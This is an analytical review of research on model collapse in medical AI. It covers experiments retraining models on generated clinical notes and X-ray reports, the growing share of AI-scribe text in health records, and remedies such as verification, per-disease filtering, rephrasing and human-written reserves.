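Most experiments on model collapse have used encyclopedia articles, children's stories or photographs. In their January 2026 preprint, *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, He, Xiang and colleagues used medical records instead. They describe severe damage within four rounds of retraining, including X-ray reports that call images of dangerous conditions normal.

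The first model, generation 0, trains on real records and then generates artificial ones. Generation 1 trains only on those artificial records and generates the training set for generation 2, and so on up to generation 4. Every generation starts from the same pre-trained parameters, so degradation can pass from one generation to the next only through the generated records.

| Real records | Number | Model |
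|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray reports from a Boston hospital | 216,307 | GPT-2 (124 million parameters) |
| Notes from i2b2, a research collection covering several specialties | 790 | GPT-2 |
| Discharge instructions from the same Boston hospital | 9,464 | GPT-2 medium (355 million) |
| Glaucoma notes from a Beijing hospital | 1,000 | Qwen3-8B (8 billion) |
| Chest X-rays with their reports | 9,781 | R2GenGPT, which joins an image encoder to Llama 2 (7 billion) |
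| Chest X-rays alone | 5,534 | A diffusion model |

He and colleagues argue that restarting from the same parameters separates the effect of the data from overfitting and catastrophic forgetting, which is only partly true. Restarting stops forgetting from building up over the generations, but a model can still forget a lot within a single generation. GPT-2 was trained on each set of reports up to ten times, and ten passes over thousands of nearly identical reports could make it worse at predicting any other text.

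### Clinical notes

The i2b2 notes give the clearest picture of the decline:

| Generation | Distinct words | Distinct medical terms | Perplexity on real notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real text | 18,970 | 656 | 17.48 |
| 1 | 18,258 | 464 | 80.72 |
| 2 | 10,988 | 379 | 213.61 |
| 3 | 7,494 | 303 | 440.49 |
| 4 | 5,850 | 222 | 786.62 |

The first generation lost 29% of medical terms but only 4% of the whole vocabulary. This fits theories of collapse, which predict that the rarer parts of a distribution disappear first. The last perplexity means that the model gave each token of a real note a typical probability of 0.13%, down from 5.7%. He and colleagues don't report the perplexity of GPT-2 without any medical training, so it's unclear whether the generated notes taught the model little or made it worse.

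The X-ray reports became even more uniform. Their vocabulary fell from 12,078 words to about 200, and 95% of the generation 4 reports followed a narrow template. None of the sampled reports mentioned a mass, a nodule or a fracture.

These models generated records for invented patients, whereas hospitals use AI to write notes about real ones. The discharge experiment is closer to practice because the model received each patient's real diagnoses and medications and wrote only the instructions. Even with real input, useful instructions, such as when to take a drug or return for a check-up, fell from 7.89 to 1.18 per 1,000 words, and generic phrases replaced them.

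In the glaucoma notes, by contrast, Qwen3-8B's vocabulary grew from 11,195 words to 37,456, while its use of terms for the different types of glaucoma fell by 78.5%. He and colleagues attribute the growth to irrelevant words. A setting that penalised repetition may have contributed by favouring new words, but vocabulary shrank in the discharge experiment, which used the same setting. A developer who monitored only vocabulary size would have thought the glaucoma notes were improving.

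The glaucoma result also shows that a larger, newer model can still lose specialised terms. However, it is a single experiment on 800 training records, and most of the other evidence on written notes comes from versions of GPT-2, released in 2019.

He and colleagues also describe the models as increasingly confident. In a smaller experiment with X-ray reports, the generation 4 model had a perplexity of 1.08 on its own output and 211.5 on real reports. But a perplexity near 1 shows only that the output is easy to predict, as repetitive text is, and doesn't measure how sure the model is of a diagnosis. The practical warning still holds, because a developer who tested this model on generated reports would see an excellent score.

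### X-ray reports that call dangerous images normal

R2GenGPT was trained on the same real X-rays in every generation, and only the reports paired with them were synthetic. The share of unique reports still fell from 96.2% to 0.9%, and the vocabulary from 8,186 words to 94. A model can reproduce nearly identical reports without using the image at all, and R2GenGPT apparently did so.

He et al. define false reassurance as a report stating that there are no acute findings when the patient has a critical one. The rate of false reassurance rose from 13.3% to 40.3%, while the rate of invented findings stayed at about 20%, so the models became more dangerous mainly by omitting findings.

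Beam search probably contributed. The model used it to generate the reports, as in the OPT-125m experiment by Shumailov and colleagues, so a rare finding could disappear from the reports even if the model still gave it some probability.

Several of the figures contradict one another:

- He and colleagues give the fall in their overall safety score as both 55% and 70%. The scores themselves, 0.843 and 0.381, imply 55%.
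- They put the share of normal reports at generation 0 at both 60% and 40.1%. The 60% may really be the share of abnormal reports, since 100 minus 40.1 is 59.9.
- By generation 4, 95.2% of reports supposedly detected a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, and 95.2% also called the X-ray normal. At least 90% of the reports would have to do both.

The way He and colleagues searched the reports may explain the apparent surge in collapsed lungs. For the safety score, a program looked for the name of each condition and checked the 30 characters before it for a negation. Normal reports often contain a phrase such as "no focal consolidation, pleural effusion, or pneumothorax", in which 43 characters separate "no" from "pneumothorax". The program would miss the "no" and count a collapsed lung. If the same search was used for the other counts, the surge is in normal reports, not collapsed lungs.

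The false reassurance rate is also hard to interpret. If 95.2% of reports call the X-ray normal, nearly every patient with a critical finding should receive false reassurance, but the reported rate is only 40.3%. That rate may be a share of all reports, in which case the risk to patients with a critical finding is much higher than 40.3%.

### Generated X-rays and other medical images

The diffusion model produced small X-rays of 128 by 128 pixels. He and colleagues compared them with real ones using the Fréchet Inception Distance, which is higher when two sets of images differ more. The distance rose from 22.9 in the first generation to 115.9 in the fourth. The share of images that appeared to show men rose from 53% to 70%. Generated X-rays don't depict real patients, so sex has to be estimated from the image, and the loss of detail may have biased the estimate.

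They also tested a single round of training. Diagnostic models trained on 5,000 generated X-rays usually did worse than models trained on 5,000 real ones, with the largest drop on lung lesions. Adding 4,000 generated images to 1,000 real ones did not consistently improve performance.

Other researchers have had better results. The review *Exploring the potential of generative artificial intelligence in medical image synthesis* cites studies in which generated images substantially improved diagnostic models and sometimes helped as much as real images. According to the review, collapse is a risk of repeated training, usually beyond three rounds. In the experiment by He and colleagues, however, the distance from real images had already more than doubled by the second generation.

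Retraining can also distort a measurement. *Monitoring morphometric drift in lifelong learning segmentation of the spinal cord* describes a model that outlines the spinal cord on MRI scans. The developers normally check the model's outlines by eye and correct the bad ones before training on them. When they retrained the model on its own uncorrected outlines, it underestimated the cord's average cross-sectional area in healthy people on all six types of scan, and its measurements varied more between scan types. Doctors treat a thin cord as a sign of damage in diseases such as multiple sclerosis, so this error could make a healthy cord look damaged.

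### Summaries that doctors had to rewrite

Two physicians edited 100 generated discharge summaries until they were fit for clinical use. There were four summaries for each of 25 patients, one from each of four generations, and the physicians didn't know which generation had written each one. In this experiment, He and colleagues numbered the generations differently, so generation 1 had trained on real summaries.

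The physicians changed 56.8% of the text in generation 1, 65.4% in generation 2, and an average of 87.6% in generations 3 and 4. With 25 patients, the first figure could plausibly be from 47% to 67%, so the increase from generation 1 to generation 2 is uncertain, but the later increase is much larger.

The model was poor to begin with. Even after training on real summaries, its output needed more than half its characters changed. A better model might decline more slowly, or it might decline just as fast from a higher starting point. This experiment can't show which.

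He and colleagues also conclude that human review fails in practice because fluent, unsafe text gets past busy doctors, but their experiment doesn't show this. The two physicians noticed that the later summaries were bad and rewrote almost all of them. To test the claim, the researchers would have had to give doctors a realistic time limit and count the errors that remained in the signed summaries.

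### Real data, more generated data and filtering

He and colleagues tested three remedies on GPT-2, using X-ray reports. Each generation trained on 5,000 reports, except where the amount of generated data grew. The mixtures used a fresh random sample of real reports each time. The table shows the results for generation 4.

| Training data | Perplexity on real reports |
|---|---|
| Generated only | 211.5 |
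| Generated only, growing to 25,000 reports | 346.6 |
| 25% real | 8.19 |
| 25% real, with filtering | 8.09 |
| 50% real | 6.81 |
| 75% real | 6.21 |

Judging by the ratios that He and colleagues give, the model trained on real reports alone had a perplexity of about 5.4. Average loss is the logarithm of perplexity. Compared with that model, training on generated data alone raised the loss by 3.66, while training on a mixture with 25% real data raised it by only 0.41. Including 25% real data therefore prevented 89% of the increase in loss. He and colleagues nevertheless conclude that at least 50% to 75% real data may be necessary, because larger shares brought further gains and protected images better.

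It isn't clear that the generated reports contributed anything. The mixture with 25% real data contained 1,250 real reports in each generation. A model trained on those 1,250 alone would have been a useful comparison, since it might have done just as well.

Adding real data did not increase the vocabulary of the output. Generation 4 used only 62 different words with no real data and 43 with 25% real data. Yet the model trained with 25% real data predicted real reports fairly well, so it can't have lost most of the words in them, even though it hardly ever used them when it generated text.

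The sampling settings help explain this. Suppose that at some point in a report, 80% of the training examples continue with the same word and 20 other words share the rest equally. GPT-2 generated text at a temperature of 0.7, which raises the common word's probability to 96%. The program then kept only the most likely words needed to reach a total of 95%. The common word reaches that total alone, so all 20 alternatives disappear from the synthetic reports in a single generation.

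Generating more reports can't fix that kind of loss, because the same words would be missing from a million reports. This may be one reason the larger set didn't help. It also meant up to five times as many training steps on repetitive text, which could account for the higher perplexity. The size of the difference is uncertain too, since the perplexity of 211.5 has a standard deviation of 209.0.

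The test also doesn't rule out a benefit from increasing the amount of generated data much faster. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* proves that, for unbiased estimates, this amount must grow faster than linearly to prevent collapse. He et al. increased it linearly, from 10,000 reports to 25,000. But the proof wouldn't apply to their sampling settings, which bias the output towards common words.

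Filtering increased the vocabulary from 43 words to 93 at the same 25% share of real data. A separate model, GPT-2 Large, converted each report into a list of numbers that represent its content. The filter kept the generated reports closest to real ones and favoured real reports that were unlike the rest. Favouring unusual real reports might account for most of the gain, because they would bring in unusual words. Even with filtering, 93 words is far fewer than the thousands in real reports.

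He and colleagues either discarded the real records entirely or mixed them into a training set of limited size. Complete replacement is useful for studying collapse because the damage appears quickly, but few hospitals would discard every human-written record. The experiments did not test keeping all the earlier data and adding to it, which is the remedy with the strongest support from other research. *Who’s afraid of synthetic data?*, a review about simulating individual patients, recommends this remedy for medical models.

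As of December 2026, no other team seems to have repeated these experiments. In *Clinical Model Autophagy*, Shih (2026) builds on them to warn of future diagnostic errors, but calls the path from retraining to harm in clinics speculative and not yet observed at scale.

### How much of the medical record AI now writes

Generated text most often enters medical records through ambient scribes, software that drafts a note from the conversation during a visit for the clinician to edit and sign. In *Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology*, Wright, Nall and colleagues (2026) describe the launch of one at Vanderbilt's health system. More than 2,400 clinicians got access on 15 January 2025. By 31 March, 1,223 of them had used it, and 20.1% of visit notes contained text it had generated.

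HealthDay's *AI scribe use modestly reduces clinical documentation time* (2026) reports on a study of 8,581 clinicians at five American academic institutions, which found that 21% had adopted AI scribes. Figures are much higher in surveys that count all uses of AI, not only writing notes. *U.S. Hospitals Race to Adapt as Generative AI Takes Hold* (Garewal, 2026) cites an American Medical Association survey in which 81% of physicians used AI.

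AI scribes may account for a larger share of words than of notes, because they tend to make notes longer. Guo, Hu and Zheng (2025) found longer notes at the University of California, Irvine, as did a newer study summarised by Wong (2026) in *AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes*.

This is far from complete replacement, as a rough calculation shows. If AI drafts 20% of a year's notes and clinicians change a tenth of the words in those drafts, 18% of that year's text is generated. If the hospital also keeps nine earlier, equally long years of notes, the share in the whole archive is about 2%. A developer who trained only on the newest year's notes would be using 18% generated text, which is still less than the 25% in the mildest mixture He and colleagues tested. That mixture raised perplexity from about 5.4 to 6.21.

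These figures could rise quickly as adoption spreads. Some hospitals also have models they could retrain themselves. Yuksel (2025) describes a European university hospital that runs Qwen3-235B, an open model, inside its record system. Over five months, 1,028 staff held 14,910 conversations with it, and drafting notes was one of the main uses. The study doesn't report any retraining, but a hospital with an open model and its own notes could retrain the model on notes the model helped draft.

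### What clinicians change before they sign

Real notes also differ from those in the experiments in that a clinician who has seen the patient can correct them, though the amount of correction varies widely. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, 2026) found that physicians in a pilot at the University of California, Davis, changed a median of 9.0% of the words in AI-drafted notes, with averages for individual physicians ranging from 1.9% to 69.3%. They left 14.9% of the notes unedited.

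The physicians also assessed 356 drafts for errors. They found omissions in 18.0%, invented information in 11.5%, and an error that could cause serious harm in 5.3%. All 31 physicians had volunteered for the pilot, so they may have been more enthusiastic about the software than most.

In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, the scribe's drafts for 248 visits contained 44,589 words. Clinicians deleted 2,274 of these and added 18,140 of their own. By these counts, about 70% of the final text would have come from the scribe. The share rises to 78% if we use the study's own total for the final notes, which doesn't quite match the other counts.

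Many of the changes concern medical facts. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, examined 713 edited passages from Irvine. Clinicians changed tests or procedures in 40.0% of them, symptoms in 30.3%, medication in 27.3% and diagnoses in 25.9%. One clinician replaced "epilepsy" with "refractory focal epilepsy", adding the kind of specific detail that disappeared from the generated glaucoma notes.

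Clinicians also restore expressions of uncertainty when they edit AI-drafted notes. In interviews for *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, one complained that the software turned "possibly this" into a definite statement. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) found that when clinicians replaced part of a draft, they added cautious wording more often than they removed it.

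Editing doesn't always make the text richer, though. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) found that clinicians mainly deleted and condensed text. The final notes had a lower density of medical terms than the drafts, and fewer everyday terms.

A simple model shows why the amount of correction matters. Suppose each new scribe reproduces 90% of the relevant details that its training notes would have contained. Without editing, only 35% remain after ten generations, and eventually none do. If $h$ is the share of details in the signed notes and clinicians restore a share $c$ of whatever the draft lacks, then

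$$h_{k+1}=0.9\,h_k+c\,(1-0.9\,h_k)$$

The share settles at 91% with $c=0.5$ and at 34% with $c=0.05$. In this model, even careless editing prevents total loss, but most of the details still disappear.

Omissions may be the hardest errors to correct, because the clinician has to notice what is missing. *For the record*, a review of scribes in dentistry and other fields, makes this point and notes that few studies measure how much editing the drafts need. It also cites a study in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. The remaining errors would still enter the training data.

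Some quality is lost before any retraining. MDLinx's *AI scribes hit the ‘modest savings’ chapter* describes a comparison of notes that 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote from the same recorded visits. The clinicians' notes were better on every measure, including accuracy and thoroughness. A new model trained on unedited scribe notes would therefore learn from worse examples than one trained on clinicians' notes.

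Clinicians' edits could be more useful for training than the finished notes, because they show what the scribe got wrong. *Actionable Feedback* (2026) studies edits to a commercial scribe's drafts as a way to improve models. Training on such corrections is quite different from the experiments of He and colleagues, whose models never received any.

Whether a developer can find the generated text depends on how hospitals store it. There seem to be no published figures on how many hospitals label AI-drafted passages in signed notes. The software company at Davis could calculate how much of each draft survived because it had both the draft and the signed note, although a technical problem limited the calculation to 960 of the 7,545 notes. A researcher who receives only the signed notes cannot reliably tell which words a model wrote.

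## Ways to keep a synthetic medical corpus varied and accurate

Developers can have a doctor, a stronger model or a simple program accept or reject each generated record before training. This check can add information the generating model lacks, but it can also remove correct records that look unusual.

### Retraining on verified records

*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, by Yi, Liu and colleagues (October 2025), analyses this kind of check in the same linear regression setting as the accumulation proof, where a model predicts a result $y$ from measurements $x$. The model estimates the true weights, $\theta^*$, from a few real results and then generates new ones. The verifier has its own estimate, $\theta_c$, and accepts a generated result if

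$$|y-x\cdot\theta_c|\le r\,\|x\|+\sigma_c$$

where a smaller $r$ makes the verifier stricter and $\sigma_c$ allows for noise. The verifier answers only yes or no, and the next model trains only on the accepted results.

A single round removes some of the first model's random error and pulls the next model towards $\theta_c$. If the verifier is accurate and accepts enough results, the next model is better than the first.

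Over many rounds, the pull towards $\theta_c$ dominates. Let $D_k$ be the expected squared distance between the model's estimate and $\theta_c$ after $k$ rounds. The limit on this distance that Yi and colleagues prove is the result of applying the following step at every round:

$$D_{k+1}\le\rho^2D_k+\frac{\rho\,p\,\sigma^2}{n_k}$$

where $\rho$ is a constant below 1, $p$ is the number of parameters, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise, and $n_k$ is the number of accepted results for each parameter in that round. Each round shrinks the remaining distance and adds some random error, which vanishes if $n_k$ grows without limit. The model therefore ends up at $\theta_c$, even if $\theta_c$ is wrong.

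Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure by 10 points on average. The first model estimates 5, the verifier's estimate is 13, and each round of retraining removes a fifth of the distance between them. The model's estimate rises to 6.6, 7.9, 8.9 and 9.7. It is nearly correct after four rounds, but then passes 10 and approaches 13. The final error of 3 is still smaller than the original error of 5. If the verifier's estimate were 16, the final error would be 6, which is worse than with no retraining. A stricter verifier moves the model to the same endpoint faster.

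The theory assumes that the true relation is linear and that the verifier's error is no larger than $r$. It also assumes that every parameter gets the same number of accepted results. This excludes cases where the verifier rejects nearly every record of one kind, which matter most for rare diseases.

Yi and colleagues also tested the idea on images of handwritten digits. Their generator started from 500 real images and retrained for 40 rounds on the 10% of its output that a verifier rated best. They selected the top 10% separately for each digit so that easily generated digits would not dominate. The final Fréchet distance from real images was 21.17, close to the 17.56 of a generator trained on 60,000 real images. The strongest verifier had itself trained on all 60,000, so the extra information still came from real data. With weaker verifiers, quality plateaued early or declined.

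### When the verifier is a language model

The theorem doesn't cover language models, but it suggests that a medical model trained repeatedly on records approved by another language model would gradually take on that verifier's understanding of medicine, including its gaps. If the verifier has never learned that heart attacks can cause jaw pain without chest pain, it may reject correct records of such patients.

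Verification helps most when the model checking the text makes different mistakes from the model that wrote it, but the two often make the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between models that are accurate, share a developer or share an architecture. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) warns that a GPT-based judge may give high marks to GPT-written clinical text that contains errors, because neither model can recognise them. HuatuoGPT-3's rubrics carried this risk, since GPT-5 Chat both wrote and helped check them.

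Adding more judges helps less than one might hope. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language models. The usual formula for $n$ equally correlated judges gives the number of independent judges they are worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)c}=\frac{10}{1+9\times0.21}\approx3.5$$

This matches the figure Hossain and colleagues report. At the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than five independent ones. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find the mistakes that judges share. For a medical corpus, that set would have to include rare diseases to reveal shared mistakes about them.

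### How a filter can delete a rare disease

Suppose a model generates 10,000 records, of which 100 describe a rare disease. A filter that favours records resembling typical real ones keeps 80% of the common records but only 20% of the rare ones. That leaves 7,920 common records and 20 rare ones, so the disease's share falls from 1% to about 0.25%. If each new model reproduces the share in its training data and the developer applies the same filter each time, the expected number of rare cases per 10,000 generated records falls from 100 to about 25, 6, 1.6 and 0.4 over the next four models. The average quality score would rise after filtering even if every deleted record were medically correct.

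The filter that He and colleagues tested on X-ray reports could have this effect. It measured how far each generated report was from its ten nearest real reports and dropped the farthest quarter. A condition with only three real reports can't provide ten close neighbours, so even an accurate generated report about it would look like an outlier. He and colleagues also favoured unusual real reports, but this would only partly offset the problem.

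A simple remedy is to rank records within each disease. If the filter keeps the best 75% for each disease, 7,425 common records and 75 rare ones remain, so the rare share stays at 1%. *Towards Label-Free Biological Reasoning Synthetic Dataset Creation via Uncertainty Filtering* (2025) compared the two approaches on a biological task and found that filtering within each class gave better data, while a single filter across all classes tended to leave too few examples of the smaller ones. Filtering within each disease depends on correct disease labels and can still favour textbook presentations.

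In experiments on generated reasoning problems, *SPARQ* (2025) found that filtering for quality helped on familiar kinds of problem, filtering for diversity helped on unfamiliar ones, and filtering for both worked best. A medical developer who tested a model only on typical patients would see the benefit of a strict quality filter but miss the weaker performance on unusual patients.

Han, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters*, train a small neural network to do the filtering. It gives each record a weight between 0 and 1, and its loss is

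$$L=L_{\text{class}}+\lambda\max\!\big(0,\;e_{\text{new}}^{\top}Pe_{\text{new}}-(1-c)\,e_{\text{old}}^{\top}Pe_{\text{old}}\big)$$

The first term penalises disagreement with labels that mark records as good or bad. In the second, $e_{\text{old}}$ and $e_{\text{new}}$ are the errors of the model's parameters before and after filtering, and $P$ sets how much each parameter counts. With $c=0.2$, this penalty disappears once filtering reduces the squared error by at least 20%.

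Han and colleagues say that this prevents collapse without needing a larger dataset in each generation. But their proof assumes that random error shrinks to zero over time, which normally requires the datasets to grow, though perhaps slowly. The theory and the filter's design also concern simple statistical distributions, which are very unlike clinical notes. And because the method measures error against the records labelled good, it can't correct for a disease missing from those records.

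A filter cannot add what the generator never wrote. Zhu and colleagues selected generated texts whose word patterns resembled human writing, but training on the selection worked about as well as training on unselected text. When they measured perplexity with Llama-3-8B, the human texts ranged from 1 to over 100, while the generated ones mostly stayed below 14, so there were few unusual texts to select.

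### Editing and rephrasing real text

Zhu and colleagues start from human text and change only its most predictable words. Llama-3-8B calculates the probability of each token in a passage given the tokens before it. If the probability is at least 0.99, the program draws a replacement from the model's eight most likely tokens. It keeps every other token, so a less predictable word, such as the name of a rare disease, usually stays in the text.

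For linear regression, they show that the error stays below

$$\frac{2\sigma^2d}{T-d-1}$$

This limit is 0.2 with the figures from the accumulation example, compared with an error of 10 after 100 generations of full replacement. The bound must depend on limited editing, because editing every result in every generation would amount to replacement. A second version of the bound assumes that the amount of editing shrinks by a constant factor each generation.

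The medical results are less impressive:

| Continued pre-training on biomedical text | OLMo-1B, average of five tests | Llama-3-8B, average of five tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.63 | 54.13 |
| Original text | 38.83 | 56.04 |
| Edited text | 40.89 | 56.48 |

Editing raised OLMo's PubMedQA score by 6.5 points but lowered Llama's by 3.8. Both models did worse on American licensing questions after either kind of medical training.

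The edits may also be very sparse. Only 27% of the biomedical tokens had a probability of 0.9 or more. If the program draws replacements at the model's ordinary probabilities, it picks the original token again at least 99% of the time. Fewer than 3 tokens in 1,000 would then change, and it's hard to see why that would improve a model much. Zhu and colleagues got better evidence by resampling the surprising tokens, those with a probability of 0.1 or less. The average score was 35.72, compared with 38.69 when they resampled the predictable ones, so preserving unusual words does seem to matter.

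Rephrasing changes much more of the text. In *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs*, Liu, Soni and Nguyen (2026) used three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to rephrase 4.6 million notes from the MIMIC collection. The rephrased notes were about as good as the originals for predicting hospital deaths and readmissions. They were worse for assigning ICD codes, the standard codes for diagnoses, with scores falling by 4% to 10%.

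Much of the loss came from long notes. When Llama rephrased a note of more than 2,000 words whole, only 31% of the original facts survived. Splitting the notes into passages of about 150 words raised this to 79%. But the share of claims that the original note didn't support also rose, from 9.6% to 13.2%, because Llama processed each passage without the rest of the note. The notes rephrased in passages contained nearly three times as many claims, so the number of unsupported claims rose from about 10 to 39 per note. A developer who splits notes to preserve rare details therefore needs to check the result against the whole original.

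The errors included blood pressure values rewritten as breathing rates, and invented names and dates where the hospital had removed the real ones. Liu and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 to check the facts in a small sample, so the exact error rates are uncertain. The rephrased notes were still useful as extra training data, especially for rare ICD codes.

### Choosing the mix of patients in advance

A language model tends to write about typical patients unless the prompt specifies otherwise. A developer can instead draw the disease, age, sex and language from a table and then ask the model to write the record. *Generating Diverse and Verified Synthetic Clinical Notes with Labels by Construction* (2026) does this for discharge letters, with up to about 50 attributes per patient. It makes the diagnosis depend on age and sex to avoid errors such as a pregnancy in a male patient. *NeMo Data Designer*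 (Greco, Mulepati and colleagues, 2026) describes general software for this kind of sampling. The software also keeps rejected records and the reasons for rejection, so a developer could check whether a filter was removing one disease more than others.

Vo, Wu and Ding (2025), in *Synthetic Clinical Notes for Rare ICD Codes*, set the number of generated notes for each code according to how many real notes, $n$, already have it:

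$$\min\!\left(\frac{0.5\times50}{\log(n+5)},\;50\right)$$

The method generates about 14 notes for a diagnosis code with one real note and about 5 for a code with 100. A separate rule gives codes with no real notes 50 each. To make the patients realistic, the method copies the full set of diagnoses from a real patient with the rare code. If there is no such patient, it uses one with a related disease and replaces that disease's code with the rare one, which may pair the rare disease with the wrong accompanying diagnoses.

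After training on about 90,000 generated notes, the better of two coding models improved its macro-F1, which counts every code equally, from 12.3 to 13.2, but it still failed on most rare codes. Vo and colleagues call the gain modest for the cost, and they didn't test whether extra training on the real notes would have helped as much.

*A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026) combines real cases with generated ones based on Orphanet, a database that lists the signs of each rare disease and roughly how often they occur. The database can fill gaps that the language model would leave, but frequencies alone don't show which signs occur together.

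Some projects leave the rarest diseases for later. *SynGP500* (2025), a set of 500 synthetic notes from Australian general practice, divides conditions into common, less common and rare, but the released notes cover only the first two groups.

Oversampling can also make a model overestimate how common a disease is. Suppose a disease affects 0.1% of patients and a developer raises it to 5% of the records. A model that learns this rate will overstate the odds of the disease by a factor of about 53. If the model gives a patient a 50% chance of having the disease, the correct figure is about 2%. A developer can correct a numerical prediction by dividing the predicted odds by 53, but there's no equally simple correction for a chat model that has learned to mention the disease too often.

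### Measures that reveal lost cases

**Coverage** is the number of diseases from a fixed list that appear in the generated records. It has to be compared with coverage in a real sample of the same size, because any sample can miss some diseases by chance. If 200 diseases each occur in 1 of every 1,000 records, even a perfect set of 2,000 records will miss about 27 of them, but a set that misses 80 is missing far more than chance would explain. The program that counts the diseases must also recognise negations, so that it doesn't count a disease the record says the patient doesn't have.

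**Perplexity on real clinical notes** shows whether a model can still predict what clinicians write. The notes must come from outside the training data and contain no generated text. Developers should also report perplexity separately for notes about rare conditions, because an average can hide very poor predictions on a few records.

**Sensitivity by condition** is the share of patients with a condition whose report mentions it. In the X-ray experiment by He and colleagues, sensitivity fell from 83% to nearly zero for fluid around the lungs and from 82% to 30% for a collapsed lung. These figures are uncertain because the program had trouble with negations, but they would have alerted a developer who saw only a stable rate of invented findings.

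Sensitivity to rare abnormalities has to be measured separately, because overall sensitivity can hide a failure to find them. Suppose a model finds 90% of 990 common abnormalities and 8 of 10 rare ones. If it stops finding the rare ones, its overall sensitivity falls only from 89.9% to 89.1%. But ten rare cases are too few for a precise estimate, since finding 8 of 10 is compatible with a true sensitivity from 44% to 97%. With 80 of 100, the range is 71% to 87%. For many diseases, hospitals would have to pool their cases to reach 100.

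These measures don't show whether a model treats groups of patients differently. *A Pipeline for Generating Longitudinal Synthetic Clinical Notes Using Large Language Models* (2026) includes a test for this, in which a language model changes the patient's gender in a note and judges compare the discharge summaries written from the two versions.

### Labels and a reserve of human-written notes

All of these tests need notes that a developer knows were written by humans. HL7, which develops the widely used FHIR format for exchanging health records, has drafted a way to label records that AI has influenced. *AI Transparency on FHIR* requires every such record to carry the code AIAST, for "Artificial Intelligence asserted". Details such as the model, the prompt and the human reviewer are optional.

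The label doesn't show how much of a record AI wrote or whether a clinician checked it. A note with one AI-written sentence gets the same code as one that AI wrote entirely. The guide allows labels on individual elements of a record, but systems often store a free-text note as a single element. Excluding every labelled note could also bias a training set, for example if family doctors used AI scribes more than surgeons did.

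The guide applies only to systems that adopt it, and it is still at an early stage. HL7 stated in its January 2026 ballot version that there was no official version yet, and the newer text is a working build for trial use.

Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable form. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), this duty applied from 2 August 2026 to new systems and from 2 December 2026 to those already on the market. Faegre Drinker (2026), another law firm, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. Malta's data protection regulator, the IDPC, notes in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) that the code, which explains how to comply, is voluntary.

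The EU's marking rule applies to the companies that provide AI systems. It doesn't require hospitals to keep the mark when a clinician edits a draft or copies it into another record, and it doesn't restrict what developers train on. He and colleagues call for rules to cover these gaps by requiring permanent labels in health records, a minimum share of verified human-written data in retraining, and a clinician's sign-off on documents for patients. Neither the EU rule nor HL7's guide sets such a minimum.

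A hospital can still set aside a reserve of its own notes, ideally from before it introduced AI scribes. It could include one part in every round of training, as in accumulation, and use the other only for testing. The reserve has to be large to cover rare diseases. If a disease appears in 1 of every 10,000 notes, the reserve needs about 30,000 notes for a 95% chance of including at least one case, and a million notes to include 100 cases on average.

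The reserve also becomes less useful as it ages. Notes from 2018 don't cover COVID-19 or drugs approved since then. To keep the reserve current, some clinicians would need to continue writing some notes without AI, which takes time, and privacy rules may limit how long the hospital can store notes.

### Languages with little medical text

In *Position: the Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026) argue that model collapse will hurt speakers of low-resource languages first and most. These languages are already rare in multilingual training data, and synthetic text can more easily swamp the small amount of human text they have.

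Suppose clinicians have written a million notes in one language and a thousand in another. If AI adds 200,000 notes in the first and 5,000 in the second, generated text makes up 17% of the first collection and 83% of the second. Jarvis and colleagues expect this kind of imbalance because generated text is cheap everywhere, while collecting human text depends on funding. Communities might have to add generated text to keep their language from shrinking further as a share of the data.

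Collapse could also increase the amount of data a community needs to catch up. In a theoretical example that starts with 1,000 data points, cutting a model's error to a tenth takes 10,000 data points if all are real and 100,000 if 10% are generated. A community that lacks the resources to collect 10,000 real examples has little chance of producing the set of 100,000.

Their own experiment is weaker support. They measured GPT-2's perplexity on sentences in several languages, then added generated sentences and measured how the distributions changed. The distributions for Swedish and Polish shifted most, although Albanian probably has less text online than either. GPT-2 was also trained mainly on English, and the authors call the result preliminary.

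Low-resource languages may not always suffer first. Jarvis and colleagues acknowledge that models may stabilise after several generations. If every language had the same share of generated text, those with the most data might plateau earlier, because the plateau matters more as datasets grow. The prediction that low-resource languages will suffer first therefore depends on how quickly generated text spreads in each language, which Jarvis and colleagues don't measure.

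The safeguards are probably also less reliable in these languages. A developer can decide that 10% of a corpus will be in Zulu, but the teacher model may write poor Zulu, and the verifier may not detect it. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* reports that the reliability of LLM judges in medicine still depends on the language. Filters can also wrongly reject text because its usage is unusual. Jarvis and colleagues cite a large web collection whose developers removed any sample containing one of about 400 offensive words, which also removed text by marginalised groups that had reclaimed some of those words. A similar rule in medicine could remove patients' descriptions of sexual health problems.

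Local clinicians could check samples of the generated text, though a language with few written notes may also have few clinicians free to do so. There is little direct evidence on how severe the losses from collapse would be in such a language, since most experiments have used theoretical models, tightly controlled datasets or languages with plenty of text.
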